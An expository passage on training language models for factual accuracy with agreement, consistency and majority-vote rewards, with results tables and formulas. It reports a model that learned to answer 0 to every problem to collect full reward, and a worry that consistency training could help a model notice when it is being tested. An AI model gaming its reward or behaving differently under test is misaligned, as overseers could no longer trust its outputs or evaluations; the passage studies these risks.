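### Training on preferences between answers

Filtering has to be repeated for every answer, whereas training on the scores changes the model itself, so the scores aren't needed after training. Training requires only a ranking of different answers to the same prompt.

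*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of training on these scores. GPT-3.5 split each response into claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 7B then answered each question 20 times. A claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group, even if that group contradicted the claim. The question scores that Bouchard and colleagues tested have the same flaw. Each response's score was the average of its claims' scores. The researchers sampled ten biographies of each person, which made 45 pairs, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring biography in each pair. The 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels.

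The table gives the average number of facts per answer. "Examples only" is the model before preference training, and "Wikipedia" is a version trained on preferences obtained by checking claims against Wikipedia.

| Model and training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, false | Medical, correct | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, examples only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1, agreement | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
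| Llama 1, Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2, examples only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Agreement-based training removed 60% to 76% of the false facts from biographies, but also some correct ones. This would be expected if the model mainly learned to leave out details it was unsure of. Training on Wikipedia checks increased the number of correct facts. On medical questions, agreement-based training helped Llama 2 but slightly increased the number of false facts from Llama 1. The chat version of Llama 2 did better than either, with false facts in its biographies falling from 6.4 to 4.8 and correct facts rising from 19.0 to 20.9.

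An automatic checker produced these counts using the same method that generated the Wikipedia preferences, which may bias the counts in favor of the models trained on those preferences. Human graders confirmed a large gain for the Wikipedia-trained Llama 1, but they didn't grade the agreement-trained models.

### Combining agreement with correctness

Yu and colleagues reward agreement only when the answer is right. Let $Q$ be 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the share of the other samples that agree with it. The reward is

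$$Q + \lambda\,\bigl[Qp + (1-Q)(1-p)\bigr]$$

where the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose Morrow was really born in York, and eight samples give York three times, Leeds four times and Hull once. With $\lambda = 1$, each York sample earns 1.29, each Leeds sample 0.57 and the Hull sample 1.00. Training makes samples more likely if they earn more than the group's average, which is 0.89 here. The repeated error becomes less likely, while York and, oddly, Hull become more likely. Scattering the errors in this way is deliberate, because it makes them easier to detect.

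The correctness term is essential. When Yu and colleagues removed it, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. Most answers were wrong at the start, so the model could earn the remaining reward by giving a different wrong answer each time.

Training with both terms raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy over four question sets from 0.75 to 0.83 for Llama, from 0.79 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.74 to 0.80 for Mistral. On HotpotQA, eight samples from the trained Llama model separated right from wrong answers better than 32 from the original model did. Llama's accuracy on that set was 27%, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone, though average accuracy over the four sets stayed within two points for every model. The method needs known correct answers, and the tests covered only short answers.

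### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for self-consistency much more broadly. They mean consistency between answers to related prompts as well as to the same prompt. A model should give the same factual answer whatever opinion the user expresses, for example, and shouldn't accept two statements that contradict each other. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise such conflicts directly. They propose adding a consistency term to the usual objective:

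$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how well a model with parameters $\theta$ does on ordinary training data, $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Their main practical argument is that checking whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers, so current language models can supply the training signal.

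Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to commit to much, or become rigid where the context should change its answer. They reply that developers should train for consistency and helpfulness together, or train for consistency afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. More speculatively, they worry that strong consistency training could push a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognise when someone is testing it. They argue that models able to describe their own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee, but still call for tests for deception.

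### When agreement is the only reward

Rewarding a model only for agreement among its answers can teach it to repeat its errors. The danger is clearest in *majority-vote training*, which samples several answers, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the samples that match it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that the method should help as long as the majority vote is more reliable than a single answer.

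But the reward doesn't depend on the truth. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, rewarding the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right. If a model answers Leeds half the time and York 40% of the time, training could make it answer Leeds every time. The consistency score of the false claim, Leeds, would rise from 0.5 to 1.0 although the model had learned nothing about Morrow.

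Experiments have produced something close to this. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest. Agreement rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with true labels, but accuracy didn't improve to match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a more extreme case. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one example, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0 and received the full reward.

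Developers can add safeguards, such as intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Whether the wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give the strongest defence of majority-vote training in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They point out that a model learns from a whole batch of prompts at once, and that all the prompts change the same parameters. In their measurements, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong vote on one problem therefore does little damage unless the errors on many problems push the parameters in the same direction. If they don't, the summed error over $B$ prompts grows only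 as $\sqrt{B}$, while the useful signal, which has a shared direction, grows as $B$.

The measurements support this for mathematics. On five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, with a cosine similarity of 1 within the margin of error. Randomly reversing 20% of the true labels left the direction unchanged. But reversing the same share by a single rule, which marked long correct answers wrong and short incorrect ones right, lowered the cosine similarity to 0.29.

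Training on true labels still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's single answers on held-out mathematics problems had risen by 24 percentage points with majority votes and 26 with true labels. The accuracy of its most common answer out of 64 had risen by 3 points with majority votes and 10 with true labels. Majority-vote training thus mostly taught the model to give, on its first attempt, the answer that would already have won the vote before training.

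These results don't necessarily conflict with the failures. Wilson and colleagues studied short runs on fresh, varied problems, and they expect trouble when a model sees the same prompts repeatedly or when many errors have a common cause. The AIME experiment used a single year's contest for training, and the model that always answered 0 had trained for more than 40 times as many steps.

The defence also seems unlikely to work for biographies. A batch of algebra problems can correct a wrong vote on one of them because the model can use what it learns from one problem on the next, but learning where other people were born doesn't help it correct Ada Morrow's birthplace. Tian and colleagues avoided part of the danger by scoring all the answers before training began, so the model couldn't raise its scores by becoming more repetitive.

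Training on agreement also makes agreement less reliable as a check on accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the average share of samples matching the most common answer exceeded the model's accuracy by 9 percentage points at the start of training and 15 at the end. In the run with true labels, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Anyone who trains a model on agreement should refit the recalibration function afterwards on newly labelled answers.
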